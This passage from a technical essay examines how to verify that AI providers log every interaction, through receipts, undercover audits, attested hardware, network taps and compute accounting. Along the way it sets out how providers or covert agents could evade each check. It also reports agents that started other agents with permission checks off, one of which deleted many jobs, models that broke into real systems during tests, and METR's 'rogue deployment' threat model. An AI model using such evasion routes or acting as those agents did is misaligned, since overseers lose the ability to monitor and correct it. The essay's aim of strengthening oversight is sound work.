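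At the rate of 0.18 percent that OKX's figures suggest, users would have about an 84 percent chance of discovering an omission of 1,000 interactions. For the fifty hidden images in the earlier example, the chance would be under 9 percent. Receipts are thus much better at exposing wholesale omission than the omission of a few carefully chosen cases, which may be the ones that matter.

Making the check easier could make omissions much more likely to be caught. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) proposes that exchanges publish their liabilities as a readable table in which customers can find their own coins, while experts check the Merkle tree. The paper estimates that this would raise the chance of catching an exchange that omits 100 customers from between 1 and 10 percent to between 39 and 99 percent. These estimates rest on participation rates that were assumed rather than measured,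 0.01 to 0.1 percent for the older method and 0.5 to 5 percent for the new one. OKX's reported figure is already above the range assumed for the older method.

### Omissions aimed at people who never check

As with random checks of inclusion promises, the formula overstates the risk to a provider that can predict who will check, though in practice the provider's predictions would be imperfect.

Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) works out what partial prediction is worth. Let $\phi$ be the share of likely checkers whom the exchange manages to avoid, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The chance that a targeted customer checks falls from $q$ to $q(1 - \phi)$, so the chance of discovery becomes

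$1 - (1 - q(1 - \phi))^m$

If the holder of each receipt has a 1 percent chance ($q$) of checking it against the log, and the provider omits 1,000 interactions without knowing who is likely to check, someone will almost certainly discover an omission. If the provider can avoid 99 percent of the holders who are likely to check, the chance of discovery falls to 9.5 percent.

A second complication, raised by Jump Crypto, is that an exchange may survive a few failed checks. Customers often misremember their balance on the day of the snapshot, and the exchange can dismiss a handful of angry posts as mistakes or rumour. The next table shows how many customers an exchange could leave out and still have a 90 percent chance of escaping, when 1 percent of all customers check.

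| Failed checks needed to expose the exchange | It cannot predict who checks | It avoids 90% of checkers | It avoids 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 105 | 1,054 |
| 10 | 624 | 6,223 | 62,214 |
| 50 | 4,122 | 41,183 | 411,795 |

Signed receipts largely remove the second complication. If a user has a receipt for an interaction that is missing from the log, anyone can verify the signature and search the log without relying on the user's word. One such case should be enough to start an investigation. If the provider withheld the receipt, however, the complaint again rests on the user's word alone, and the larger numbers in the table apply.

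Receipts alone don't stop a provider from predicting which users will check its records. A cryptocurrency exchange can see which customers check because they have to do it through its website. Jump Crypto describes an exchange that takes 24 hours to answer each request for a proof, during which it restores that customer's balance to its records and removes another customer's. The exchange could then omit almost every customer and still pass every check.

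An AI provider could use similar signals, such as whether someone has ever asked for an inclusion proof. Unlike an exchange, it can also read users' conversations and guess which users would rather have no record of them.

A provider that has a day to log each interaction can wait to see who asks for a proof, then log only those interactions before the deadline. If it must log the interaction before sending the answer, it has to predict who will ask, using only the user's past behaviour and the request itself.

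### Automatic and anonymous checks

The simplest solution is to have software do the checking, so that users don't need to understand Merkle trees or remember to visit a page. Jump Crypto imagines a browser extension that verifies a customer's balance in the background and keeps track of trades so that it raises few false alarms. An AI log is easier to check, because the software only has to store receipts and compare hashes.

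The software that checks a user's receipts should come from someone other than the AI provider, such as the maker of the browser or the phone's operating system, or its code should be open to inspection by outsiders. Martin Monperrus, in *verify proof of reserves*, complains that the exchange Kraken showed customers a message that it had found their account in the tree, without supplying the data and code to verify this. An AI provider's chat app could similarly display a green tick that users have no way to verify.

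Even widely adopted checking software can fail if the provider can see who has it. If 30 percent of users check automatically and the provider cannot identify them, omitting ten interactions carries a 97 percent chance of discovery. A provider that can identify them will choose its ten from the other 70 percent and face no risk of discovery. The software should therefore fetch its data without identifying the user, for instance from an independent copy of the log. At a million interactions a day, the full list of hashes is small enough for many devices to download.

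A provider could also send every user the proof without being asked, as Jump Crypto suggests for exchanges. The provider would then not learn who had looked at their proof. If the log adds each entry before the answer goes out, the inclusion proof can be sent with the answer. Jump Crypto worries that sending proofs to all customers would confuse many of them and cause false alarms, but software that handles the proofs silently would avoid most of that.

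Mohamed and Karame try to make most checks unnecessary. In their design for exchanges, the customer must sign every change to a balance, and outside auditors can verify, without seeing the balances, that all the signatures exist. A customer who does nothing for a year is protected, because the exchange cannot lower the balance without a signature. They developed the design partly because some customers might agree to be left out, which those customers' own checks would not reveal.

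The method would only partly carry over to AI logs. It could prevent a provider from altering or removing old entries in an account. But the exchange can still refuse to make a change that a customer requests, so Mohamed and Karame have each customer check once after every request. An exchange's customer may go months without making a request, but every interaction with an AI is a new request, so the user's software would have to check every time, just as it does with ordinary receipts.

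### Auditors who pose as users

An auditor can open accounts, use the service like anyone else and keep the receipts. Jump Crypto recommends this for exchanges because professionals make fewer mistakes than customers and can investigate after one or two failed checks.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for AI that detects a different kind of cheating, in which a provider secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it charges for. With every answer, the provider sends a commitment to values that the model computed along the way, such as its scores for possible next words. These values are hard to fake well without running a good model. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after receiving an answer, reveals its identity and demands a proof that the advertised model would have produced nearly the same values.

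This works because the provider has to commit to the values before it knows which requests come from the auditor, so it can't prepare a special answer for the auditor or change the values afterwards. Generating a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but the provider only has to do it for the audited requests. Recording and committing to the values for all requests reduced throughput by 1 percent or less.

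Guo and colleagues calculate that auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, even if the test detects only one in a hundred false answers. The number of audits needed does not depend on how many requests the provider handles.

Returning a commitment with each answer does not show that a log is complete, because a provider could run the right model, return correct commitments and log nothing. But if the provider also had to put each commitment in a public log, undercover auditors could send test requests and check for the matching entries. This check needs no computationally intensive proof and almost always detects a missing entry. If a provider omitted 1,000 of a million interactions at random, 3,000 test requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one omitted interaction.

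The auditor would have to change one step of IMMACULATE, in which it reveals itself immediately after the answer. If the provider has a day to add each entry to the log, this would warn it to log the test requests in time. The auditor should wait until the deadline has passed, then check the log through an independent copy so that the test accounts stay useful.

A provider can also hide embarrassing interactions by cheating on far fewer requests than it would need to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider misbehaves on at least 10 percent of requests, because cheating less often would hardly be profitable. A provider that wants to hide fifty images among a million interactions has to omit only 0.005 percent of them, and 3,000 random tests would have just a 14 percent chance of finding an omission.

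Auditors are much more likely to catch omissions if they send the kinds of request that a provider would want to hide. If 5,000 of the day's million requests were for sexualized pictures of real people, and the provider omitted fifty of those at random, 300 test requests of that kind would give auditors a 95 percent chance of detecting an omission. The tests would have to look like real requests, from accounts with a plausible history and means of payment, since a provider that recognised them would log them all. Nine reporters sent Grok requests of this kind after X announced its new restrictions. With receipts, they could also have checked whether the company's log contained the pictures Grok made for them.

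## Recording at a point the provider cannot avoid

Receipts and undercover tests expose an omission only if somebody outside the company took part in the interaction, so they miss use by staff and by agents that work only inside the company. Another way to get an independent record is to place a recorder where every interaction has to pass and keep it out of the provider's control. The mail gateway that revealed the fourth email was such a recorder, because every email the firm sent had to go through it.

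Every AI interaction must pass through the processor that runs the model. Unless it starts and ends inside the data centre, it must also pass through a cable leaving the building. Researchers have proposed recorders for both places.

### A program that cannot answer without logging

Suppose a provider publishes the program that serves its model. The program computes an answer, sends a commitment to an independent log, and releases the answer only after receiving the inclusion proof. Shaw's test system withheld its decisions in a similar way, but its operator could have replaced the software at any time. Attested hardware lets outsiders notice a replacement, because the processor can prove which program it is running. The proof, called an attestation, takes six steps.

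1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software before running it.
3. The program creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private half in memory that the provider's other software cannot read.
4. The user's software sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the hash of the program and the program's public key.
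5. The user's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published program.
6. If both match, it encrypts the request with the program's public key, so no other program can read it.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement. If an engineer removes the logging step, the program's hash changes and the user's software won't send the request. Someone outside the provider still has to read the published code and confirm that it produces the expected hash, because the hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does.

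Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, works much like this. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect and lists its hashes in a public append-only log. A user's device sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running software on the list. Apple uses this mechanism to show that its program is designed to keep no trace of a request after answering it, but a provider could use the same mechanism to show that its program always keeps a record.

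In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare six ways to check how a company or state uses AI chips. They expect security features built into the chips to offer the clearest view, because each chip could log traces of its own activity. But they find that this approach has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

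### What attestation leaves open

An attestation covers one machine. A provider could run 10,000 attested servers and 200 ordinary ones, and all 10,000 attestations would be genuine. A user whose software requires attestation is protected from the ordinary servers, but an employee testing an unreleased model or a customer who wants to leave no record could still use them.

The provider also has the machines in its own building, where its staff can open them. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They used it to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers. A provider with such a key could run any program and sign a statement that it was running the published one.

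Outsiders also have to trust the chip's maker, which could keep copies of the keys or build in a weakness. Cankaya thinks rival states will never trust each other's chips in this way (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, working paper, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026). Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

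A regulator overseeing a company in its own country can probably trust a reputable chip maker's attestations, as long as the chip maker and the AI provider are separate companies. Google designs its own AI chips, so a regulator relying on their attestations would partly be trusting Google.

Some engineers would add a second processor to check the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the chip in a tamper-protected enclosure and recomputes random parts of the chip's results. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests that such hardware could issue receipts for the work it has checked. This would reduce the need to trust the AI chip, but someone would have to design and manufacture the new hardware and install it next to every chip.

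### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A network tap copies or hashes the traffic on a cable, so it can record what servers send and receive without anyone having to trust them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap called the Secure Gateway Device, which would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The provider's own offices count as outside, so requests from its staff would pass through the device too.

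```
                               provider's copy
                                      ^
                                      |
                       hashes --> splitter --> verifier
                         ^
                         |
 user <--> decryption <--> gateway device <--> AI servers
```

The verifier is whoever checks the provider, such as a regulator or another state. A user's request takes the following path.

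1. The request arrives encrypted, and the provider's equipment decrypts it near the edge of the data centre.
2. The gateway device hashes the decrypted request and passes it on to the AI servers.
3. The answer returns the same way, and the device hashes it before it leaves.
4. The device sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. The provider gets an identical copy.
5. Both sides note when the hashes arrived and store them.
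6. The provider keeps the full text of the traffic, along with a list of which interactions each hash covers.
7. Months later the verifier may pick a hash and challenge the provider to produce the data behind it.
8. The provider enters the data into a closed facility, where computers recompute the hash and examine the contents. The verifier learns the result but never sees the data.

The device must also suppress hidden signalling, because the provider could otherwise send unrecorded answers concealed in its ordinary traffic.

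The device receives a stream of small packets and cannot detect where one conversation ends and another begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at a time. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash begins with the remaining 40. A provider challenged on the first hash therefore has to produce both answers, and a single missing token would give the wrong hash.

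If a provider made fifty images and left them out of its log, the verifier would still hold hashes that cover them, because the images passed through the device on their way to the users. If the verifier challenges one of those hashes and the provider produces the data, the facility can look for the image in the log and find no entry. If the provider has deleted the data, it fails the challenge. The provider could label that traffic as a software update, but the facility would compare the label with the contents.

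These hashes are the outside trace missing from the two worlds in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. If every link had a tap, a truthful provider and one that had made fifty unlogged images would leave different hashes with the verifier. The verifier would still have to challenge the right hashes, or enough of them at random.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to reveal undeclared computing, not to audit conversation logs, so someone would have to add the comparison with the log. The provider would also have to keep all traffic for as long as the verifier may issue challenges, which conflicts with users' rights to have conversations deleted. A signed deletion record, like the one in the chat transcripts of Xing and colleagues, might excuse the provider from producing the deleted text. However, one hash usually covers several people's messages, so deleting one conversation would make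 the other messages under that hash impossible to verify.

### Watching each other's equipment

A dishonest verifier could build a tap that sends out the provider's trade secrets along with the hashes, and a dishonest provider could tamper with the hashes before they reach the verifier. The two sides could try to agree on one processor that both trust, but arms-control specialists failed to build one.

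Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with optical splitters. Data centres send most long-distance traffic as light through glass fibres. In the simplest kind of splitter, a manufacturer fuses the cores of two fibres so that the light in one divides between both, and each branch carries the same signal. The splitter has no chip or software, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

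The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on its output sends the provider a copy, and the provider recomputes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the verifier's processor sent even one extra number, the provider would see it. The provider can watch the output but cannot alter what reaches the verifier.

Before leaving the building, the hashes pass through forwarding equipment that the provider controls, which gives the provider a further safeguard against leaks. A second splitter after that equipment sends a copy of the forwarded hashes back to the verifier's processor. The processor compares this copy with the hashes it sent, so the provider cannot drop or change one unnoticed.

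The closed facility works on a similar principle. In Cankaya's working paper, it contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data and examine it separately, and the facility releases a result only if they agree. An investigation starts if they disagree, or if the facility re-runs a declared piece of work and gets a different output.

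### Cheap parts and no working device

A tap at the edge of a data centre would cost very little compared with the chips inside. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 AI chips exchanges about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world when it only answers requests. To be safe, Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic. Handling that would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. The calculation is modelled on an xAI data centre that cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01 percent to the cost.

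Taps on the cables between machines inside the data centre would cost more, between 0.2 and 1.5 percent of the total. The cables that link the chips carry so much data that a tap could probably record only random samples. A splitter does not work where the chips communicate over copper instead of glass.

Storage is the larger expense. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They deliberately assume a wasteful setup in which every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging, and the device hashes each packet separately. Over a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the provider would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic. At early 2026 prices, the provider's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. Recording one hash for every hundred packets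 would reduce the verifier's hashes to 2 petabytes.

These estimates leave out guards, inspectors and the closed facility. A tap on the only link to the outside also has to be very reliable, because a broken tap would cut the chips off from customers. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips can earn about $100,000 a day.

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They argue that faster hardware exists for each part. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, where some traders have an interest in hiding what they do. Those devices are evidence that a tap can keep up with fast traffic, but not that it would withstand a provider with a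 great deal to gain from defeating it. Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

### Limiting the output that nobody can explain

A hash commits the provider to its traffic, but the traffic might contain hidden information. A companion proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, addresses this by limiting how much of the output a permitted computation can leave unexplained. As with the gateway device, all traffic passes through equipment that records commitments. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the provider has to show that an approved model was likely to produce it from the recorded input.

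If the approved model, run again on the same input, predicts every token exactly, the output contains nothing beyond the declared answer. If the re-run leaves four equally likely tokens at some point, the provider could have used the choice among them to convey two bits of other information. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on how many bits of undeclared work could have left the building inside declared answers.

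In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how to stop someone from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. For one model with 30 billion parameters, their checks reduced the information anyone could hide this way to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token.

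Even that adds up across a large site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a total of 40 megabits per second for 200,000 chips running at full speed, enough to carry off a one-terabyte model in under three days or to send about 2,500 unlogged text answers a second at two kilobytes each. An ordinary customer could not read those answers without special software, so the gap matters mainly for a provider's own secret use of its models. The figure assumes that the provider controls every output and that re-runs do not match exactly. Recent work on making models' arithmetic repeatable could bring the rate close to zero.

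### Accounting for the chips' time

A provider could also use a model in secret and send almost nothing out. An agent might search the company's own files for a week and report a single sentence. Taps at the edge would record very little of this, but the agent would have occupied AI chips all week, and someone could ask what the chips were used for.

Compute accounting compares the work a provider declares with the work its chips could have done. If verified work accounts for the data centre's full capacity, no capacity is left for undeclared work. In practice, verified work always falls short of full capacity because chips wait for data, break down and stand idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore requires the operator to show only that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation.

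Compute accounting can rule out a secret training run but still leave room for many unlogged conversations. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and the provider accounts for 99 percent of their 240,000 chip-hours a day, the remaining 2,400 chip-hours equal 100 chips running around the clock. That is far too few to train a leading model, which takes thousands of chips for months. But at 2,000 tokens a second each, those 100 chips could write about 17 million answers of 1,000 tokens every day, more than many services produce in total.

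The verifier also needs to know how busy the chips really were. The chips' own counters are under the provider's control, so several researchers have suggested measuring electricity use from outside. In November 2026 Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a power meter could miss. They divide the energy that a chip uses into three parts:

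$E = r_{dec} C_{dec} + r_{cov} C_{cov} + E_0$

Here $C_{dec}$ and $C_{cov}$ are the numbers of declared and covert operations, $r_{dec}$ and $r_{cov}$ are the energy per operation of each kind, and $E_0$ is the energy the chip uses regardless. The meter measures only the total. The energy per operation varies a lot with the numbers the chip multiplies and their storage format. A provider can therefore do its declared work using little energy, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference for covert work.

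Covert work also needs free time on the chip. Write $h$ for the share of the chip's capacity that declared work takes up. The covert work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of

$h (r_{hi} - r_{lo}) / r_{cov} + b$ and $(1 - h) \gamma$

where $r_{lo}$ and $r_{hi}$ are the lowest and highest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, $b$ allows for uncertainty about $E_0$, and $\gamma$ is how much faster the chip can run covert work by using a simpler number format. On Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for declared operations and a minimum of 0.51 for covert ones. Their other figures give $b$ = 0.26 and $\gamma$ = 2. The worst case comes at $h$ = 0.42, where the first limit is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16 and the second is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

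In the worst case, the meter could miss more covert work than the chip's entire normal capacity. A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, so Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and cheating workloads that used the same total energy. The cheating runs hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity, enough to make a power meter a poor check on its own.

The upper limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet do securely. It falls to 0.059 with two further restrictions, on the kind of covert work and on the chip's idle power. All of these figures come from one chip model and its own energy sensor, not an outside meter. Even at 0.059, a data centre big enough for a million interactions a day could run tens of thousands of covert ones as well.

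Compute accounting is a poor way to look for missing log entries, but it makes large amounts of internal work harder to hide. Cankaya's working paper argues that compute totals show too little about what a model did and that a verifier needs evidence of each separate computation, which is clearly right for checking a log.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

A tap records activity only at the data centre where it is installed, so a verifier also has to establish that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. Cankaya and colleagues deal only with known data centres.

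A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town, needs thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers and employs many people. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden sites through intelligence work, interviews with staff and programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, supplemented by satellite images. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a secret site and how loyal they are. Reliable records of who owns which chips would also help.

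These methods suit a search for large training runs, and Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for months. A provider that wants to keep fifty images out of its log needs only one server, which could sit in an office cupboard. Satellites will not find that server, and chip records might not either. The provider could not easily move a substantial part of its public service to such machines, because customers' requests would have to reach them and the move would create more bills and contracts and involve more engineers. With taps in place, a provider could therefore still hide small amounts of deliberate, private use, but it would have little room to omit a noticeable share of its customers' conversations.

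### Guards and secrets

Taps at the edge miss any information that leaves some other way, so the verifier has to be sure that the tapped cables are the only connection. Cankaya's working paper proposes that the verifier continuously monitor who enters and leaves, what equipment they touch, the wiring of the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also examine random samples of components. Seals and cameras help, but Cankaya does not expect them to replace physical monitoring in the foreseeable future.

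The demand is less extreme if the provider needs to avoid being caught. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying, but a provider that wants to appear honest has to get past every guard, seal and inspection each time it cheats, so several imperfect checks can deter it. But someone has to pay for the guards at every site for as long as the arrangement lasts, which could easily cost more than the taps.

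A hash may fail to match because the provider cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or because the software in the closed facility malfunctioned. If the verifier excuses every mismatch as a fault, the provider can cheat safely, but treating every mismatch as cheating will soon make the arrangement collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

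Providers will worry about their secrets because the taps handle every customer's conversation in readable form. Sending only hashes to the verifier solves most of this problem, but the verifier could still recover short pieces of text by guessing, as with hashed prompts in a public log. If each hash covered a single token and the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend removing this problem by putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about a hundred packets together.

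The closed facility is more exposed to leaks, because the verifier's own computers handle readable data there. Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter, for example by revealing a fact about a customer. The facility can be as small as three racks of servers, so it is much easier to guard than a whole data centre. A provider with sites in many countries would need a facility at each site or would have to move confidential data between sites.

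### Built for treaties

Most of this research is aimed at agreements between rival states. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. Cankaya's working paper assumes that both sides have the best hackers in the world and that a government may conspire with all its companies. Under those assumptions, splitters, guards and duplicate computers are hard to do without.

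A regulator checking a company has an easier task in several respects. It can require taps by law, question employees under oath and fine a company that obstructs it. It could appoint an auditing firm to run the taps and the closed facility, and the company could sue the firm if secrets leaked. About 100 telecoms providers in the United States already accept something comparable, a passive probe on their networks that lets the police carry out lawful wiretaps. Attested hardware is also more attractive, because the regulator and the company may both be willing to trust the same chip maker.

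The regulator's task is harder in another respect. To find out whether a company hid its fifty worst answers, the regulator can tolerate almost no gaps in the record, whereas a treaty against dangerous training runs can tolerate small ones, since a few unexplained chip-hours do not produce a leading model. The regulator would also have to justify the expense and intrusion of guarded data centres for a much smaller harm than those arms control addresses.

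Many AI providers rent their chips from cloud companies, where recording could start at lower cost. The cloud company already runs the network at the edge of the building and bills its customer for chip-hours. If it also hashed the traffic and gave the hashes to a regulator, the provider could no longer leave interactions on those machines out of its log without the cloud company's help. This would be far weaker than the gateway device, particularly where the cloud company has invested in the provider or is the provider itself.

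## Ways of leaving interactions out that remain

A provider with something to hide will leave out interactions that nobody outside the company has recorded, or falsify the entries it keeps. An auditor who suspects fraud starts by asking how a dishonest manager could get around each control. Four methods are worth testing against an AI log.

### A second service route

Interactions will be missing from the log if some requests reach the provider's model by a route that never writes to it. This route might be a special arrangement for one customer, or an old interface that nobody switched off. An auditor who examines only the log will find nothing wrong, because the interactions it does contain are recorded correctly.

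Routes outside the normal records also arise by accident and can last a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations that outside contractors held with its models to give feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of which exchanges the filters flagged. Anthropic could search the conversations afterwards only because it had kept transcripts. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the search flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

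The second route would not appear in the provider's own counts or in a public log. But customers who normally get receipts would notice if the receipts stopped, and a network tap would record the traffic if it passed through a tapped data centre.

If customers pay for the second route by the token, an auditor can also compare the tokens billed with the tokens logged, and confirm the bills with the customers and their banks. If a month's invoices cover 1.02 billion tokens and the log contains 1 billion, the provider would have to explain the difference of 20 million. The comparison doesn't work for free services, flat monthly fees, or use by the provider's own staff, who pay nothing.

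### A customer who agrees to keep no receipt

A provider can still leave interactions out of the log if the customer agrees to discard the receipts for them. Auditors face the same problem when they write to a company's customers to confirm what those customers owe, because the check fails if a customer is in on the fraud.

This arrangement is safer for the provider than targeting users who seem unlikely to check, because the provider no longer has to guess who will check. The probability $q$ that a user checks is now zero, so the chance of discovery, $1 - (1 - q)^m$, is also zero however many interactions the provider omits. Auditors who pose as ordinary users won't discover the arrangement either, because the provider logs their requests normally.

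A company might want such an agreement because it fears that its staff's chatbot conversations will appear in a lawsuit. Other agreements to keep no data are open and lawful, such as the contracts some business customers have with providers. However, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

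A contract that bars the provider from keeping a customer's text need not leave a gap in the log. The provider can log a commitment to each interaction and then discard the text, so the interaction is still counted even though nobody can open the entry. A provider that claims a complete log should state how many of its entries cannot be opened for this reason. Otherwise it could use such contracts as an excuse for logging nothing at all for those customers.

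Exposing secret collusion requires a third party. If the customer's agent made a payment, the bank has a record. A network tap hashes the traffic whether or not the customer agrees, but the verifier still has to challenge the right hashes. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of messages are suspect, 460 random checks give a 99 percent chance of picking at least one suspect message. If the collusion covers only fifty of a day's million interactions, the verifier would need nearly 90,000 checks for the same chance.

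### Use inside the company

When a provider's own staff use a model, no customer receives a receipt or an invoice. These interactions may matter a great deal, because staff often have access to unreleased models, sometimes without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives unusually detailed figures on internal use. Anthropic has AI models check some of this traffic afterwards for misbehaviour. The share they check varies widely, according to figures reported by ai.rud.is. A scaffold here is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

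| Internal traffic | Share that the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding scaffolds | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These figures are shares of traffic that a monitor reads, and they don't measure how much internal use Anthropic records. A company can store every conversation and read one in five thousand, or read everything in its log while some employees' use never enters the log.

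An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and monitoring did not cover those agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

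In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on its most sensitive clusters. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal use of its leading models as agents. That is real progress, but outsiders can't tell from "most" which uses remain unmonitored.

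A search of the records, however large, can't show that every interaction was logged, because it covers only the transcripts that exist. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter what period, models and types of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other incidents. There had been a fourth, in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to find all four.

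If a group of AI agents ran inside a provider without any human's knowledge, the provider's log would be incomplete and the provider would not know it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models independently, calls this a "rogue deployment". In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. The companies gave METR nonpublic information for the study, including how they used their models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

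A company can calculate what share of its traffic escapes monitoring only from the traffic it has counted. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, besthub.dev's summary of METR's work, says OpenAI reports that less than 0.1 percent of its agent traffic escapes its automated monitors. An agent that left no record would be missing from both the escaped traffic and the total in that figure.

A tap at the edge of the data centre would record requests from the company's offices but miss agents that work entirely inside it. Attested hardware could cover those agents, but only if every server had it.

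### An entry that is present but false

A provider can also log every interaction but falsify some entries. Suppose Grok makes a sexualized picture of a real woman, and the provider logs a refusal. The log still has one outcome for that attempt, so the totals of attempts and outcomes agree. No sequence number is missing, and every inclusion proof is valid.

The usual reply is that an auditor can re-run the logged interactions. If the log records the model, the request and the settings, a trusted copy of the model should reproduce the logged answer, and the entry is suspect if it doesn't.

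Language models normally generate tokens partly at random, but that need not prevent this check. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value, called a seed, determines all the random numbers, so the software should pick the same tokens if the model, input, settings and seed are the same.

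Running a model twice on the same input doesn't always produce the same output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers. An auditor who demanded an exact match would accuse honest providers.

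### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the one the auditor's copy would have chosen.

1. The provider records the request, the answer, the seed and the settings.
2. The auditor feeds the request and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model. The copy scores every position in one pass, which typically runs three to five times faster than writing the answer.
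3. At each position, the auditor regenerates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to the scores.
4. The auditor subtracts the total for the logged token from the highest total.
5. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with what honest runs produce.

Write $\ell_i$ for the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ for its random number and $T$ for the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers count. If the auditor's copy would choose token $a$ and the log contains token $b$, the difference is

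$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_b + T g_b)$

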